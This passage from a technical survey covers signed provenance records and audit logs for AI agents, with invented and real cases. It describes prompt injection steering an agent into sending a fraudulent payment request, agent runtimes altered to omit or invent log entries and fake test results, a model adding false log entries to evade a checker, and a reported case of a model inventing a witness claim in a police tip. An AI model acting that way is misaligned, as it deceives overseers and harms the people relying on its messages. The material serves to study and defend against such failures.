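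Jia and colleagues' method, PromptLocate, looks specifically for injected instructions. It splits the text where the meaning shifts, uses a trained detector to find segments that contain instructions, and looks for nearby segments that don't fit the rest of the document. Jia and colleagues report accurate results on eight existing attacks and eight designed to evade it. But when the AttnTrace researchers tried it on long documents, about 93% of the tokens it marked were not part of the attack. They suspect PromptLocate's detector had not been trained on long texts. PromptLocate would also miss a page that stated as fact that the supplier had a new account. TracLLM and AttnTrace can find such a page, but they can't show whether its author was lying or mistaken.

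TracLLM's mathematical guarantee covers two idealised situations, one where the model needs all of the responsible passages to produce the output and one where any of them is enough. Real cases can mix the two. More importantly for B's case, TracLLM and AttnTrace always return their top five passages, even if the agent made a mistake and nobody planted anything. The investigator still has to read the passages and repeat the run without them.

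### What the signature still contributes

Advertising signed outputs as a defence against injection would be wrong, because the runtime signs only after the model has chosen its words. The signature could even help the fraudster. If the customer's app had displayed "Verified: Company B" beside the payment request, the customer would have had more reason to trust the request. An app that checks these records should tell users that the message came from B's system and that nobody has checked whether it is true.

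Signing is still useful when an agent follows injected instructions, because the record gives the investigator a fixed starting point. It identifies which instance of B's agent released the message and when, so the investigator can go straight to what that instance had read before 9:25. Without the record, A and B could each insist that the message came from the other, and both would have a reason to delay handing over their logs.

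The record also lets B limit its response to the affected instance, which it can suspend, strip of permissions and clear of memory while the rest of the service keeps running. If B's records include input hashes, B can search them for the poisoned page's hash to find other agents that read the same version. B doesn't have to revoke its signing key, because the agent never had access to it.

Finally, the record makes it hard for B to dismiss the message as a forgery. B can still say that a web page hijacked its agent, and this may well be true. But if B signed hashes of its agent's inputs at the time, it will have to produce a page whose hash matches one of them.

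## Tracing an output that passed through several deployers

The record of B's payment message lists one of company A's records as its parent. If this link is correct, the message belongs to the order A passed to B, and the customer has reason to question A as well as B. But B's runtime filled in the parent field, so the field alone shows only that B, or somebody with B's key, linked the message to A. The investigator also needs evidence that A agreed.

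These disputes get harder as more companies take part. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a user who asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Without a record of each handover, the user can't tell which of the three agents was at fault. The paper proposes that every participant record its own actions, and that a separate record of each handover name both the delegator and the delegatee.

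Liu and Yu ask whose signatures such a record needs. They call each handover from a parent agent to a child agent an edge. The records from the original task to the final output form a path.

### How somebody could falsify a path

Suppose that A delegates to B, and B delegates part of the work to company D. The path to D's output then has three records. Liu and Yu consider five ways to falsify such a path:

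- insert a record that has no genuine parent
- remove B's record and attach D's record directly to A's
- move D's record into the path of a different order
- change A's record after B has referred to it
- give a parent more children than it allows

The signature on each record has to cover the record's link to its parent. If the records are signed separately without links, someone can remove B's record and the signatures on the other two will still be valid. An unsigned hash of the parent doesn't expose the removal either, because whoever alters the path can recompute the hash. Each of Liu and Yu's records also includes its depth in the path, so a verifier who receives two records, the last with a depth of three, knows that one is missing.

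The limit on children is different, because every child may have a valid record. To enforce it, the parent has to sign a maximum and the verifier has to keep count.

### Three ways to link the records

A signed linked list works like the hash chain for streamed messages. B's runtime puts a hash of A's record in its own record and signs the whole record. Anyone who later changes A's record, or removes a record from the middle of the path, breaks the chain.

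The Merkle variant replaces this hash with the root of a Merkle tree built from all the records so far, which helps a verifier who has only part of the path. It gives an investigator who has the whole path a second consistency check, but B alone still computes and signs the root.

The third design is a co-signed DAG. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a set of points joined by arrows that never form a loop, which suits tasks that split into several branches. When an edge crosses from one deployer to another, both deployers sign the same statement:

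$$\tau = \mathrm{canon}\big(d,\; \mathrm{SHA256}(\mathrm{canon}(v_A)),\; \bar{v}_B\big), \qquad \sigma_{AB} = \big(\mathrm{Sign}_A(\tau),\; \mathrm{Sign}_B(\tau)\big).$$

Here $v_A$ is A's record, $d$ is a fixed label that stops anyone from reusing the signatures in another protocol, and $\bar{v}_B$ is B's record, complete except for the list of edge signatures, which is left blank because a signature can't cover itself. A and B both sign a statement that this exact record of B's is the child of this exact record of A's. B then adds the two signatures to its record and signs the finished record as usual. An edge between two agents of the same deployer needs only that deployer's signature.

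Having both sides sign a record is an old idea. In *XChange* (2020), a blockchain-based system for trading assets, both traders sign each transaction and add it to their own chains. If one trader later alters its chain, the other can prove the change by showing both versions.

B's record includes the hash of its output, so B's runtime has to prepare the payment message before it can ask A to sign. A receives the record but not the message. A's signature therefore means that the record belongs to the order A gave B, not that A approved the text. In the invented case, an honest A would probably have signed, because B's agent was working on A's order. Co-signing would not have stopped the fraud, but it would have prevented A from denying the connection.

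### When a thief has B's key

A thief who has copied B's key may want to name A as the parent, either to make a fraudulent message more convincing or to direct suspicion at A. With a linked list, this takes four steps:

1. Obtain a copy of one of A's records. The record doesn't have to be secret, and B may have received many.
2. Write a fraudulent payment request and hash it.
3. Fill in a record with B's name, the hash of the request, and the correct hash of A's record.
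4. Sign the record with B's key.

The verifier finds a registered key, a valid signature and a correct parent hash, so it accepts the path even though A has signed nothing. The Merkle variant fails the same way, because the thief can compute the new root from records already available. A dishonest B could do the same without any theft.

With co-signing, the verifier also looks for A's signature on $\tau$ and doesn't find one. A signature copied from a genuine edge would fail verification, because $\tau$ includes the new output hash and nonce.

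Liu and Yu prove this using a game in which the attacker receives B's private key and may ask A to sign genuine handovers. The attacker wins by producing an edge from A to B that the verifier accepts although A never signed its statement. For the co-signed DAG, the probability of winning is negligible, meaning too small to matter in practice, as long as Ed25519 signatures are unforgeable and nobody can find SHA-256 collisions. The attacker wins with probability 1 against the linked list and the Merkle variant.

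An accepted edge in the co-signed DAG must contain A's signature on $\tau$. If A never signed $\tau$, the attacker has forged a signature, which contradicts the assumption about Ed25519. The proof also needs collision resistance because $\tau$ contains only a hash of A's record, so an attacker who could easily find collisions could substitute another record with the same hash. For the linked list and the Merkle variant, the steps above are the proof, since the attacker can carry them out every time.

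The result depends on whose key the attacker has:

| Keys the attacker has | What the attacker tries | Linked list or Merkle variant | Co-signed DAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's | Name A as the parent without A's agreement | Succeeds | Fails |
| A's | Change A's record after B has referred to it | Fails | Fails |
| B's | Rewrite B's own records at the end of the path | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| A's and B's | Invent a handover from A to B | Succeeds | Succeeds |

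### What co-signing leaves open

The third row of the table is a bigger problem than it may look. Suppose B's agent sends five messages for one order. B could make its first record the child of A's record and each later record the child of B's previous one, so that only the first would need A's signature. A thief with B's key could then attach a fraudulent message to a genuine, co-signed record, and the path back to A would pass every check. B can prevent this by making every outgoing message a direct child of A's record, but then it needs A's signature for each one.

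The theorem also assumes that A signs only genuine handovers. If A's signing service approves every request that arrives with B's signature, the thief can ask it to sign, at least until the registry revokes B's key. A should check that the order exists and is still open and, if the record names a recipient, that the recipient makes sense. Even with these checks, A can't judge a message's content from its hash.

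A and B can sign any history they like if they cooperate, and so can a thief who has both keys. Records from other parties may contradict that history. In Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture, the services that agents call keep their own records of each request, but Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that this doesn't solve collusion across all roles.

Co-signing also makes B depend on A. If A is offline or refuses to sign, the delegation fails. Liu and Yu suggest queuing requests between deployers, which is fine for a weekly report but much less suitable for a purchase that must complete in seconds.

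Finally, a complete path reveals who worked for whom, and A may not want its customers or competitors to learn which subcontractors it uses. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the list of earlier participants with an opaque identifier when a task leaves an organisation, but a verifier who sees only the identifier can't check those participants' signatures.

### What the tests measured

Liu and Yu tested their verifier on 27,000 falsified paths, 1,000 for each combination of design and type of change, and it accepted none of them. For 15,000 paths, covering all five types of change, the verifier checked only the ancestry. For the other 12,000, covering every type except excess children, it checked both the ancestry and the output records. An unexpected crash would have stopped the experiment instead of counting as a rejection.

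Zero acceptances in 1,000 attempts gives a 95% upper bound of 0.38% on the acceptance rate for each combination. This bound covers only changes from a list that Liu and Yu wrote themselves, so it isn't the chance that a real attack succeeds. The signatures and hashes should make all of these changes detectable, so the test checks the code. For example, it would have exposed a verifier that failed to compare parent hashes.

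Liu and Yu measured the co-signed design's speed across a network by running it on three Amazon cloud servers in separate availability zones (isolated groups of data centres). One server held the parent's key, one held the child's, and the third coordinated the test with public keys only. All 1,000 valid paths passed. Issuing the evidence took 3.651 milliseconds on average, and complete verification took 5.015. The system also rejected a replayed record, an unregistered parent and a revoked child key, and it stopped when the parent refused to sign.

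Another test included a real language model. On one laptop, Liu and Yu ran separate processes for a parent, a child agent and a tool server. For each task, the parent found the child through its published description and sent it a request. The child called the tool, and a local Llama 3.1 model wrote the output. They ran 30 tasks in each of three conditions, rotating the order:

| Condition | Mean time per task | 95th percentile | Size of evidence |
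|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 770.8 ms | 846.0 ms | None |
| Linked list | 826.2 ms | 941.1 ms | 1,868 bytes |
| Co-signed DAG | 813.1 ms | 927.7 ms | 2,096 bytes |

Every path with evidence passed verification. Liu and Yu also tested a false claim of parentage made with only the child's key. The linked list accepted the claim, but the co-signed DAG rejected it.

The co-signed DAG was 13.1 milliseconds faster than the linked list, even though it needs an extra request to the parent, an extra signature and a larger record. The differences between the conditions must therefore be partly noise. The model took an average of 681.3 milliseconds per task in the co-signed condition, so a 2% variation in its speed would be enough to reverse the order.

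The separately measured steps give a better estimate of the time the co-signed evidence adds. Issuing the evidence took 11.6 milliseconds and verifying it took 16.7, a total of 28.3 milliseconds, or about 3.5% of the average task time. The co-signed tasks took 42.3 milliseconds longer than the tasks without evidence, so about 14 milliseconds of that difference came from something else.

Two real companies would probably see longer delays. The laptop test didn't use a public network, and neither test included encrypted connections, a separate key-management service or a production authorisation service. The cloud test also left out the model. If A's signing service is on another continent, a single round trip can take 100 milliseconds or more, several times the delay Liu and Yu measured. That may be acceptable for an agent that spends minutes on a task, but it is less acceptable if A has to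 sign for every message.

### Signing the handover in advance

A can also record its agreement before B starts work. In Prakash's AIP, the delegating agent signs a block that names the delegatee and gives the task's purpose. Someone who steals B's key can't forge that block. Liu and Yu's comparison table correctly lists AIP as having no parent co-signature, but AIP, unlike the linked list, does contain evidence of the parent's consent.

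*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) uses advance signatures for tasks in which each agent does part of the work and passes on the rest. The user signs the original request, with a deadline and a list of permitted agents. Each agent then signs a message containing its own result, the remaining work, the next agent's name and a hash of the previous message. When a task splits into parallel branches, each message refers to all of its predecessors, so these records can also form a DAG.

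In the invented case, A's message would name B, and B's next message would contain the hash of A's message. Each company would have signed its side of the handover without an extra round trip. But A signs before B's output exists, so if A has given B a genuine order, someone who stole B's key can sign a false result for it without contacting A.

Co-signing's main advantage over signing in advance is that it ties A's signature to one output record. Because A sees only a hash, the value of this advantage depends on A's checks. A deployer that would approve such requests automatically gains little from co-signing and might as well sign in advance.

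Some disputes remain even when everyone signs. If company B says that company A's message arrived with an invalid signature, and A says that it sent a valid one, the records can't show which is right. Laws and colleagues treat both companies as suspects. They prove that at least one of the two is at fault, assuming that messages between honest agents arrive unaltered. Over many tasks, a company that keeps having such disputes with different partners is more likely to be the one at fault.

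They also treat two different signed messages from the same agent, for the same step of the same task, as proof that the agent is malicious. This would be unsafe if B's key were stolen, because the thief could sign a second version of B's message and frame an honest B.

Signatures can't show that an agent did its work properly, so Laws and colleagues added a language-model auditor. They tested 13 kinds of attack in teams of four agents. The receiving agents always detected the four kinds that broke the signed chain, but could only narrow the blame to two agents. For the other nine, the auditor read the completed trace and named one agent. It was right in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the attack, and did worst when an agent had passed on a corrupted intermediate result. But the auditor's instructions were to assume an attack had happened, so the test doesn't measure how often it would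 accuse an innocent agent after an ordinary mistake.

### Recording what the human asked for

Signed records can show that A passed a task to B, but not what the person who started the task wanted. To record this, an HDP token begins with a signed statement of who authorised the task, what they asked for (in ordinary language), and what limits they set. Each agent that handles the task then adds an entry summarising how it understood its part.

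Every agent may stay within its permissions while the task drifts away from the request. *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (Dalugoda, 2026), an October draft of the specification, compares this to an intern who is sent out for a coffee and returns with a pound of beans. If the customer asked A to "order 200 filters from our usual supplier", and B's entry reads "told the customer to pay into a new account", an investigator can see where the task changed. But an agent that follows injected instructions may write a misleading entry, so the draft recommends that software outside the agent's control write it where possible.

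In the current version of HDP, the organisation that issues the token signs every entry with its own key, so if A is the issuer, A signs the entry that names B. Dalugoda states that this signature doesn't show that the named agent agreed to the handover or even knew about it. The linked list has the opposite weakness, because B can name A as a parent without A's consent. HDP also requires the issuer to be reachable whenever an agent adds an entry, which is the main inconvenience of co-signing, but it doesn't provide the second signature.

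HDP's threat model leaves out key theft; in the original paper, Dalugoda treats a stolen issuer key as a problem of operational security, not of the protocol. A thief with B's key would gain nothing, because B signs nothing, but a thief with A's key could forge the whole token, including the customer's request. The October draft describes a planned, optional system in which each delegator signs a new key for the next agent and adds it to the chain. Dalugoda notes that this plan doesn't yet cover a key stolen during a task.

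An agent can also shorten an HDP chain without detection. Each signature covers only the earlier entries, so B could delete the last few entries to hide what its subcontractors did, and the remaining signatures would still verify. The recipient can compare the last entry with the agent that presented the token, but if B presented it, the two will match. Liu and Yu's records avoid this problem when the investigation starts from a harmful message, because that message's record is the end of the path and links back through its parents.

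The October draft forbids services from using HDP tokens to decide whether to allow an action. Earlier versions included checks for that purpose, but Dalugoda removed them because a second access control system gives attackers another target. A missing or invalid token is now something for an auditor to look into.

HDP and co-signed records could work together. A could put a hash of the HDP token in the optional attributes of its own record before delegating to B. B's co-signed record contains a hash of A's record, so an investigator could follow the signatures from the payment message back through B and A to the customer's original request.

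## Finding outputs that were never recorded or were recorded falsely

Some investigations start without a reported message. Suppose a regulator asks B for a record of everything its purchasing agent sent on 3 November, and B hands over 40 records with valid signatures. The agent may still have sent a 41st message. B's runtime signs only what goes out through the "send message" tool, so if the agent can run shell commands, it could have used one to send an unsigned email. One of the 40 records could also be false, because a faulty or dishonest runtime can sign a record of a delivery notice that it never sent.

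A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since their author signed them, and it is complete if it has an entry for every event it is supposed to cover. Signatures and hash chains are evidence of integrity, but not evidence that the log is complete or that its entries were true when the runtime wrote them.

### False records that pass verification

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on coding agents in *Hearsay*. They gave aider, an open-source coding agent, a hash chain over its own record, then modified aider to write false records. In 14 runs, it left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a sentence the model had never written, claiming that the agent had re-run the tests and they had all passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs. A digital signature would also have verified, since aider would have signed the false records.

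They also looked for anything stronger in 16 open-source agent frameworks, but none keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the runtime. Three keep an append-only log that the runtime itself writes, and one of these adds a checksum that the runtime also computes. The other 13 have no such log. A language model read each framework's source code three times and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. Another company's model agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and gave the remaining framework partial credit. Human reviewers checked other parts of the audit but not this one. The audit excluded closed-source products, so it doesn't show what records they keep.

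Records can also have gaps when nobody is being dishonest. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends more than one, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection in its record. In 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls (9%) were missing from the saved records, mostly for this reason or because SWE-agent had rejected one of the call's arguments. Rejected calls never took effect, so a log of released outputs would not need them. But someone investigating why B's agent sent the payment message would want to see that the agent had tried something similar twice before.

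Such gaps seem to be uncommon in the other agents. Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records from five coding agents with an outside log and found 33 that would mislead a reader, 31 of them from SWE-agent.

### How often readers notice an altered record

Dai and colleagues tested whether close reading can reveal a false record. They copied 115 records and altered each copy in one place by removing, changing or adding an entry. Three language models and a panel of 20 people judged the originals and the altered copies without seeing the two versions side by side.

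| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Unaltered originals flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but mainly because it flagged so many records overall. If one record in ten had been altered, about four fifths of Gemini's warnings would be false, and so would about half of Sonnet's.

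Missing entries were especially hard to notice. DeepSeek flagged 22% of the records with an entry removed, hardly more than the 20% of untouched records it flagged. It flagged 80% of the records with an invented entry, probably because an invented entry can conflict with the rest of the record, while a careful deletion creates no conflict.

These rates apply to careful alterations, and clumsier ones would probably be easier to catch. The researchers repaired their alteration script five times, until Sonnet could no longer reliably pick out the altered copy when given both versions.

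Given the record, the same models correctly named the software fault in 74% to 91% of runs. But they claimed that 87% to 96% of the passages they cited rested on something other than the agent's own words, when the true figure was 41% to 69%. An investigator who asks a model to analyse B's log may therefore get a correct and confident explanation, but the model's confidence is not evidence that the log is complete.

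### Comparing the record with one kept outside the runtime

The alternative is a second writer, a party outside the recorded system that keeps its own record of the same events. Dai and colleagues placed one at two points that a coding agent can't avoid. A proxy between the runtime and the model logged every request and reply, and a monitor on the computer logged every process the agent started and every file it changed. The researchers call the combined log the ledger. They compared it with the runtime's record as follows:

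1. Split both into units, each of which is one piece of model text, one tool call's arguments or one tool output.
2. Look for each of the ledger's units in the runtime's record. If one is missing, the runtime left it out.
3. Look for each of the record's units in the ledger. If one is missing, the runtime invented or changed it.

The last step needs a short list of exemptions, because runtimes legitimately write some text themselves, such as error notices.

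In the 28 runs where aider wrote false records, the comparison found every omission and every invented sentence. The researchers then tried it on each altered record alone, without the original, as an auditor would have to.

| Records | Omissions found | Changes found | Inventions found | Total found | Unaltered records flagged as invented or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out records, five agents | 43 of 44 | 28 of 28 | 38 of 43 | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
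| New runs with GPT-5.5, three agents | 29 of 30 | 16 of 17 | 19 of 19 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Later runs with GPT-5.5, two more agents | 21 of 21 | 10 of 12 | 21 of 23 | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The single false alarm in the first row understates how often the comparison raises false alarms, because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after reading those records. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the comparison flagged 37 of the 115. The second row is a fairer test because they fixed every rule before the runs, but zero false alarms in 84 records is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%. The search for omissions flagged 15 of those 84 records, all for real gaps that SWE-agent had left.

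The third row also uses a corrected figure. The researchers' preregistered scoring script initially found only three of one agent's eight omissions because it could not read the agent's database format properly. It found all eight after they decoded the format.

To test the comparison against an attacker who knew the rules, Dai and colleagues gave a language model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add an undetectable false entry to each of 100 records. All 65 attempts with new text failed. The other 35 repeated something the agent had really said or received, and all passed because the comparison checked only whether the ledger contained the text. After the first 50 attempts, the researchers wrote a stricter rule that usually lets each ledger entry match only one entry in the record. It caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered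 records from one of the agents. The original weakness would matter for B if someone falsified a record to show B sending a genuine warning twice when B had sent it once.

A runtime can also give the model false results. In another test, a modified runtime replaced the output of a failing software test with a passing result before the model saw it. The proxy logged the same false result as the runtime, so comparing their records would not have revealed the replacement. The monitor on the computer had logged the test program's exit code, a number that programs return to report success or failure. It exposed the replacement in all 11 runs where the runtime had a failing result to replace, and raised no alarm in 14 runs where the runtime did not falsify results.

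Whoever runs the ledger could rewrite it, so the researchers asked the model's provider for its own stored copies of the calls in the 84 runs. All 708 copies matched the ledger exactly. But the provider returned copies of only about 73% of the calls for the two agents in the third row.

This suggests another source of evidence in B's case: the developer of the model B rents may have a copy of the request to use the "send message" tool, even if B kept no ledger. That copy would show that the model wrote the message, but not that B's runtime sent it, and it wouldn't cover a message that an employee typed. The investigator should ask quickly, since the researchers collected their copies within a day and the developer may not keep such copies for long.

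The study's main limit is that it covers only five coding agents on 14 programming tasks of at most seven minutes each. Nobody has run the same test on agents that send messages or make purchases. The ledger also can't confirm the instructions a runtime reports receiving from its user. The last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so it doesn't pass through the proxy. The one change missed in the second row was to an output of this kind.

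The proxy added about a millisecond to each call. The ledger took up 2.78 times as much storage as the records, mainly because two of the agents rewrite their whole record at every step and the researchers kept every version. They estimate that 1.08 times would be enough.

Dai and colleagues registered 59 predictions for their later experiments, of which 45 held, one held in part, 11 failed and two became irrelevant. Several of the failed predictions were about the checks. They predicted, for example, that the comparison would find at least 90% of the changes to the records of opencode, one of the two agents they added later, but it found five of seven. Both missed changes were in a display copy of a file that no rule read. The team had also expected at least half of the runs with a faked test result to end with the software still broken. Only 2 of 14 did, which left few cases for studying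 how a faked result misleads a reader. In both cases, Sonnet correctly reported that the fault remained when it had only the record, but reported that the agent had fixed it when it also had the ledger, which repeated the faked result. A second record is therefore most useful when a program compares the two records entry by entry, and less useful as extra reading for a model.

### Why B's own records can't show that nothing is missing

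Even with better signatures or stricter formats, a second writer would still be needed. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof of this for claims of the form "every action of this kind met this policy", such as B's claim that a person approved every message its agent sent about payment details. An auditor can find that the records support the claim, contradict it, or leave it undecidable.

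Let $w$ be one possible history of the period, and let $\rho(w)$ be the records the auditor would see if that history were the true one. The auditor's verdict $V$ can depend only on the records, so

$$\rho(w_1) = \rho(w_2) \quad \Rightarrow \quad V(\rho(w_1)) = V(\rho(w_2)).$$

In history $w_1$, B's agent sends 40 messages, all with the necessary approval. In history $w_2$, it sends the same 40 and an unapproved payment request, which B leaves out of its log. The auditor sees the same 40 records in both histories. "Supported" would be wrong in $w_2$ and "contradicted" in $w_1$, so an auditor who wants to avoid error has to answer "undecidable".

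The same argument works for any number of records. Whenever the claim is true, there is another possible history with one more message, which breaks the policy and which B didn't record. If B wrote all the records, they are identical in both histories, so they can't support the claim. Signing the records or depositing a hash of the log with an outsider doesn't help, because the signatures and the hash are also identical in both histories.

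Zhao assumes that the audited party may leave out actions but never invents them, whereas the modified aider did both. The proof still holds, because allowing invented actions lets even more histories fit the same records, which makes the auditor's position worse.

Contradicting a claim is much easier than supporting it. Zhao uses the example of a firm whose agent emails documents. The firm claims that in March, each time the agent emailed an attachment outside the firm, a person had already approved a permission naming the recipient and the attachment. The agent writes a signed and hash-chained log, a permission server logs each approval, and a mail gateway logs every email that leaves. The gateway's log shows that one email went to a press address. The agent's log shows that somebody clicked a confirmation in the chat window, but the permission server has no matching approval. If that server's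 log is complete, this one email refutes the claim for the whole month.

A discrepancy between two logs may prove less. At another point in the example, the gateway log lists four emails from the agent's account, but the signed log contains only three. The signed log still passes verification, but the firm could have rebuilt the whole chain without the fourth email, because nobody outside the firm has a copy of the log's latest hash. Alternatively, the agent may have sent the email by a route that the signed log doesn't cover, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao draws no conclusion about the fourth email until another record shows who sent it, and recommends that the gateway record which program submitted each email.

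Zhao invented this case for teaching and did not run an agent. The proof is simple because most of its conclusion follows from the assumption that B can omit a message without leaving a trace. It is useful in practice because it shows what a remedy has to change. A claim of completeness can be supported only if an unrecorded message would leave a trace in a record that B doesn't control, or if B's agent can't send a message without creating a record.

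### Numbering records and closing unsigned routes

Keita and Homan include the second of these conditions in what they call agent non-repudiation. The deployer first chooses which kinds of action the log must cover, such as messages, file changes and handovers to other agents. The system provides non-repudiation for those actions if, after the session, nobody can do any of the following without a verifier detecting it:

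- deny that an action took place, or that a particular agent performed it (existence)
- claim that its inputs or outputs were different (content)
- claim that it happened at a different point in the session (order)

These guarantees apply only to logged actions, so Keita and Homan also require completeness "by construction". The software must never let a covered action take effect before its entry is in the log, which rules out relying on the agent to log its own actions.

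Sequence numbers help establish the order of records and detect later deletions. The runtime can number everything an agent instance sends, just as it numbers the segments of a streamed message. If A has record 17 and the customer has record 19, the investigator can ask B for record 18. But the runtime assigns a number only when it makes a record, so an email sent through an unsigned route leaves no gap. B can also drop the last few records without detection, unless a recipient has one of them or B has deposited the final number with an outsider.

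Numbering has drawbacks. Customers could estimate how much business B does by comparing the numbers on two messages. If B runs the agent on 20 servers, they need either a shared counter, which slows them down, or 20 separate sequences. With separate sequences, B should register each one in advance, since otherwise it could withhold a whole sequence without leaving a visible gap.

B can close the unsigned routes by making every output pass through a gateway. In the 84 runs with GPT-5.5, Dai and colleagues isolated each agent so that it could reach the network only through the logging proxy, and no connection succeeded by any other route. B's gateway could also hash each outgoing message and deliver it only if the runtime had already submitted a signed record with the same hash. The agent's shell command would then fail to send the email, because no record would match the email's hash.

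K-Veritas, a tool that Keita and Homan built, uses a similar rule inside the agent software. A recording hook commits each covered action to a hash chain before the action takes effect, and an outside server signs the start and end of the chain. Coverage depends on where the hook is placed and which actions are on the list. If the list includes shell commands but not network connections, the log may show that the agent ran a script but not what the script sent. B also controls the computer that runs the hook. Keita and Homan acknowledge in their threat model that a compromised operating system can feed false data to such software.

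A gateway can disrupt an agent's work. When Dai and colleagues first repeated the aider test with the network closed off, the software could not download a settings file and fell back to a much lower limit on the length of the model's replies. Seven runs ended after a single call, and the researchers had to fix the problem and repeat the test. An agent that browses the web has far more connections that could break, and if the gateway itself fails, B's agent can't send anything. The gateway also has to see messages unencrypted to hash them, so customers' correspondence could leak from there too. Zhao recommends that a second writer keep only the fields an auditor needs and limit who can read them and for how long.

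Zhao treats the gateway as independent if a different team in the same firm runs it. This is reasonable when a firm is checking its own agent, but a regulator investigating B would regard B's IT department as part of B. In that case an outside company should run the gateway, or at least receive a copy of each log entry as it is added. Even an outside gateway covers only the systems connected to it, so an employee could still copy the agent's text into a message on a personal phone.

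### Receipts from the services an agent calls

The services that sign receipts in Figuera's Sello are also second writers, and they are already outside B's control. If the messaging company that delivers B's messages used Sello, it would work like this:

1. B's agent presents an access token that contains the public encryption key of the agent's owner, the party on whose behalf it acts. The token's issuer has signed it, so the agent can't substitute another key.
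2. The messaging company checks the token and carries out the request.
3. It writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time.
4. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's key, signs it with its own key and submits it to a public transparency log.
5. The owner later searches the log for a hash of the token, checks the signatures and decrypts the receipts.

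B's runtime has no part in making the messaging company's receipt, so the receipt would still show that a request had arrived even if the runtime skipped its own output record.

A receipt is 467 bytes, regardless of the size of the request. On a laptop, creating one took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. At those speeds, a service handling 1,000 requests a second would use a little under half of one processor core to create receipts, and an owner could check 100,000 in about half a minute. These figures come from a test with a simulated log, and Figuera did not measure how long it takes to submit receipts over a network.

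Figuera designed Sello for an owner who distrusts the company running the agent. If B is both the owner and the operator, B has the only key that opens the encrypted receipts, so an investigator needs B's cooperation to read them. An investigator who has the token can still read the outside of each receipt, which is enough to count the receipts and see which services signed them. Figuera suggests encrypting the receipts so that a regulator can open them too, but has not built this.

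Sello also depends on honest services. A messaging company that colluded with B could issue false receipts or none. Figuera assumes that at least one of the services an agent calls is honest, and points out that a real task usually leaves receipts from several. But if only the messaging company handled the payment request, the other services can't replace its missing receipt. An agent that uses only services without Sello leaves no receipts, so its log looks the same as that of an agent that did nothing.

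Searches of the log can also return incomplete results. If 20 receipts match a token and the log's operator returns only ten, all ten will pass every check. Figuera lists three remedies: the operator can sign a statement that the results are complete, the owner can download the whole log and search it, or services can send each receipt to several independent logs. The first version of Sello includes none of them.

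When Figuera published the protocol in May 2026, no service had adopted it, and Figuera admits that services had no reason to. They would bear the burden of making receipts, while the benefit would go mainly to the agents' owners. This might change if a law required receipts, if payment systems paid only the services that issued them, or if customers paid more for those services. Until then, an investigator is more likely to find ordinary, unsigned server logs at the messaging company, which, like receipts, are independent of B.

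### A proposed standard in which every party keeps records

Second records are much easier to compare if everyone uses the same format and identifiers. Kühlewind and Birkholz have drafted an auditing architecture for the Internet Engineering Task Force that is meant to provide both. Agents record their actions and handovers, the user's system records requests and approvals, and each service records the request that actually arrived, regardless of what the agent reports. A shared trace identifier travels with the task so that an auditor can link the records.

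The auditor can then check each party's record against its neighbours'. If the messaging company has a record of B's payment request and B doesn't, the auditor can tell from the shared identifier that the request belonged to A's order, and knows what to ask B for. Without the identifier, the auditor would have to match the logs by time and content.

The draft also allows a weaker arrangement, in which the agent's own host acts as its recorder. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that the recorder may then collude with the agent, and propose either an independent recorder or registration in a transparency log. By Zhao's argument, the log alone would not be enough, because B could still leave a message unregistered. The draft also does not solve the problem of a service refusing to record what it received.

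The proposal is at an early stage and doesn't yet define a final record format. The field names in its examples are placeholders. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked for a session for the organisation's members to discuss the work, but the request was declined on 6 July. The current draft dates from 7 September. After the organisation's November 2026 meeting, it was still an individual submission that no working group had adopted. It will expire on 11 March 2027 unless its authors renew it.

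## Using signed records in an incident investigation

Three incidents from the summer of 2026 show how outsiders have learned which company's agent had acted on their systems. None of the published accounts mentions a signed output record. In two of the incidents, the affected organisation didn't know anything had happened until the deployer told it.

### Three real incidents

On the night of 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through the Philadelphia police's website for unsolved murders. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The instructions barred the model from logging in, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid filling in forms. The model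 wrote in the tip that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description.

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted. Anthropic told the police on 7 October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the submission in the website's tip records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Nobody disputed where the tip came from, because Anthropic's log and the website's records agreed.

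A signed record would probably have changed little, since the form presumably had nowhere to attach one. If Anthropic had published the tip's hash in a public log, an officer could have found it, but only after suspecting that the anonymous tip came from an AI agent. A signed web request that covered the form's contents would have been more useful, because the police server could have stored the sender's identity with the tip. A detective who took the tip seriously could then have used that identity to try to find the witness.

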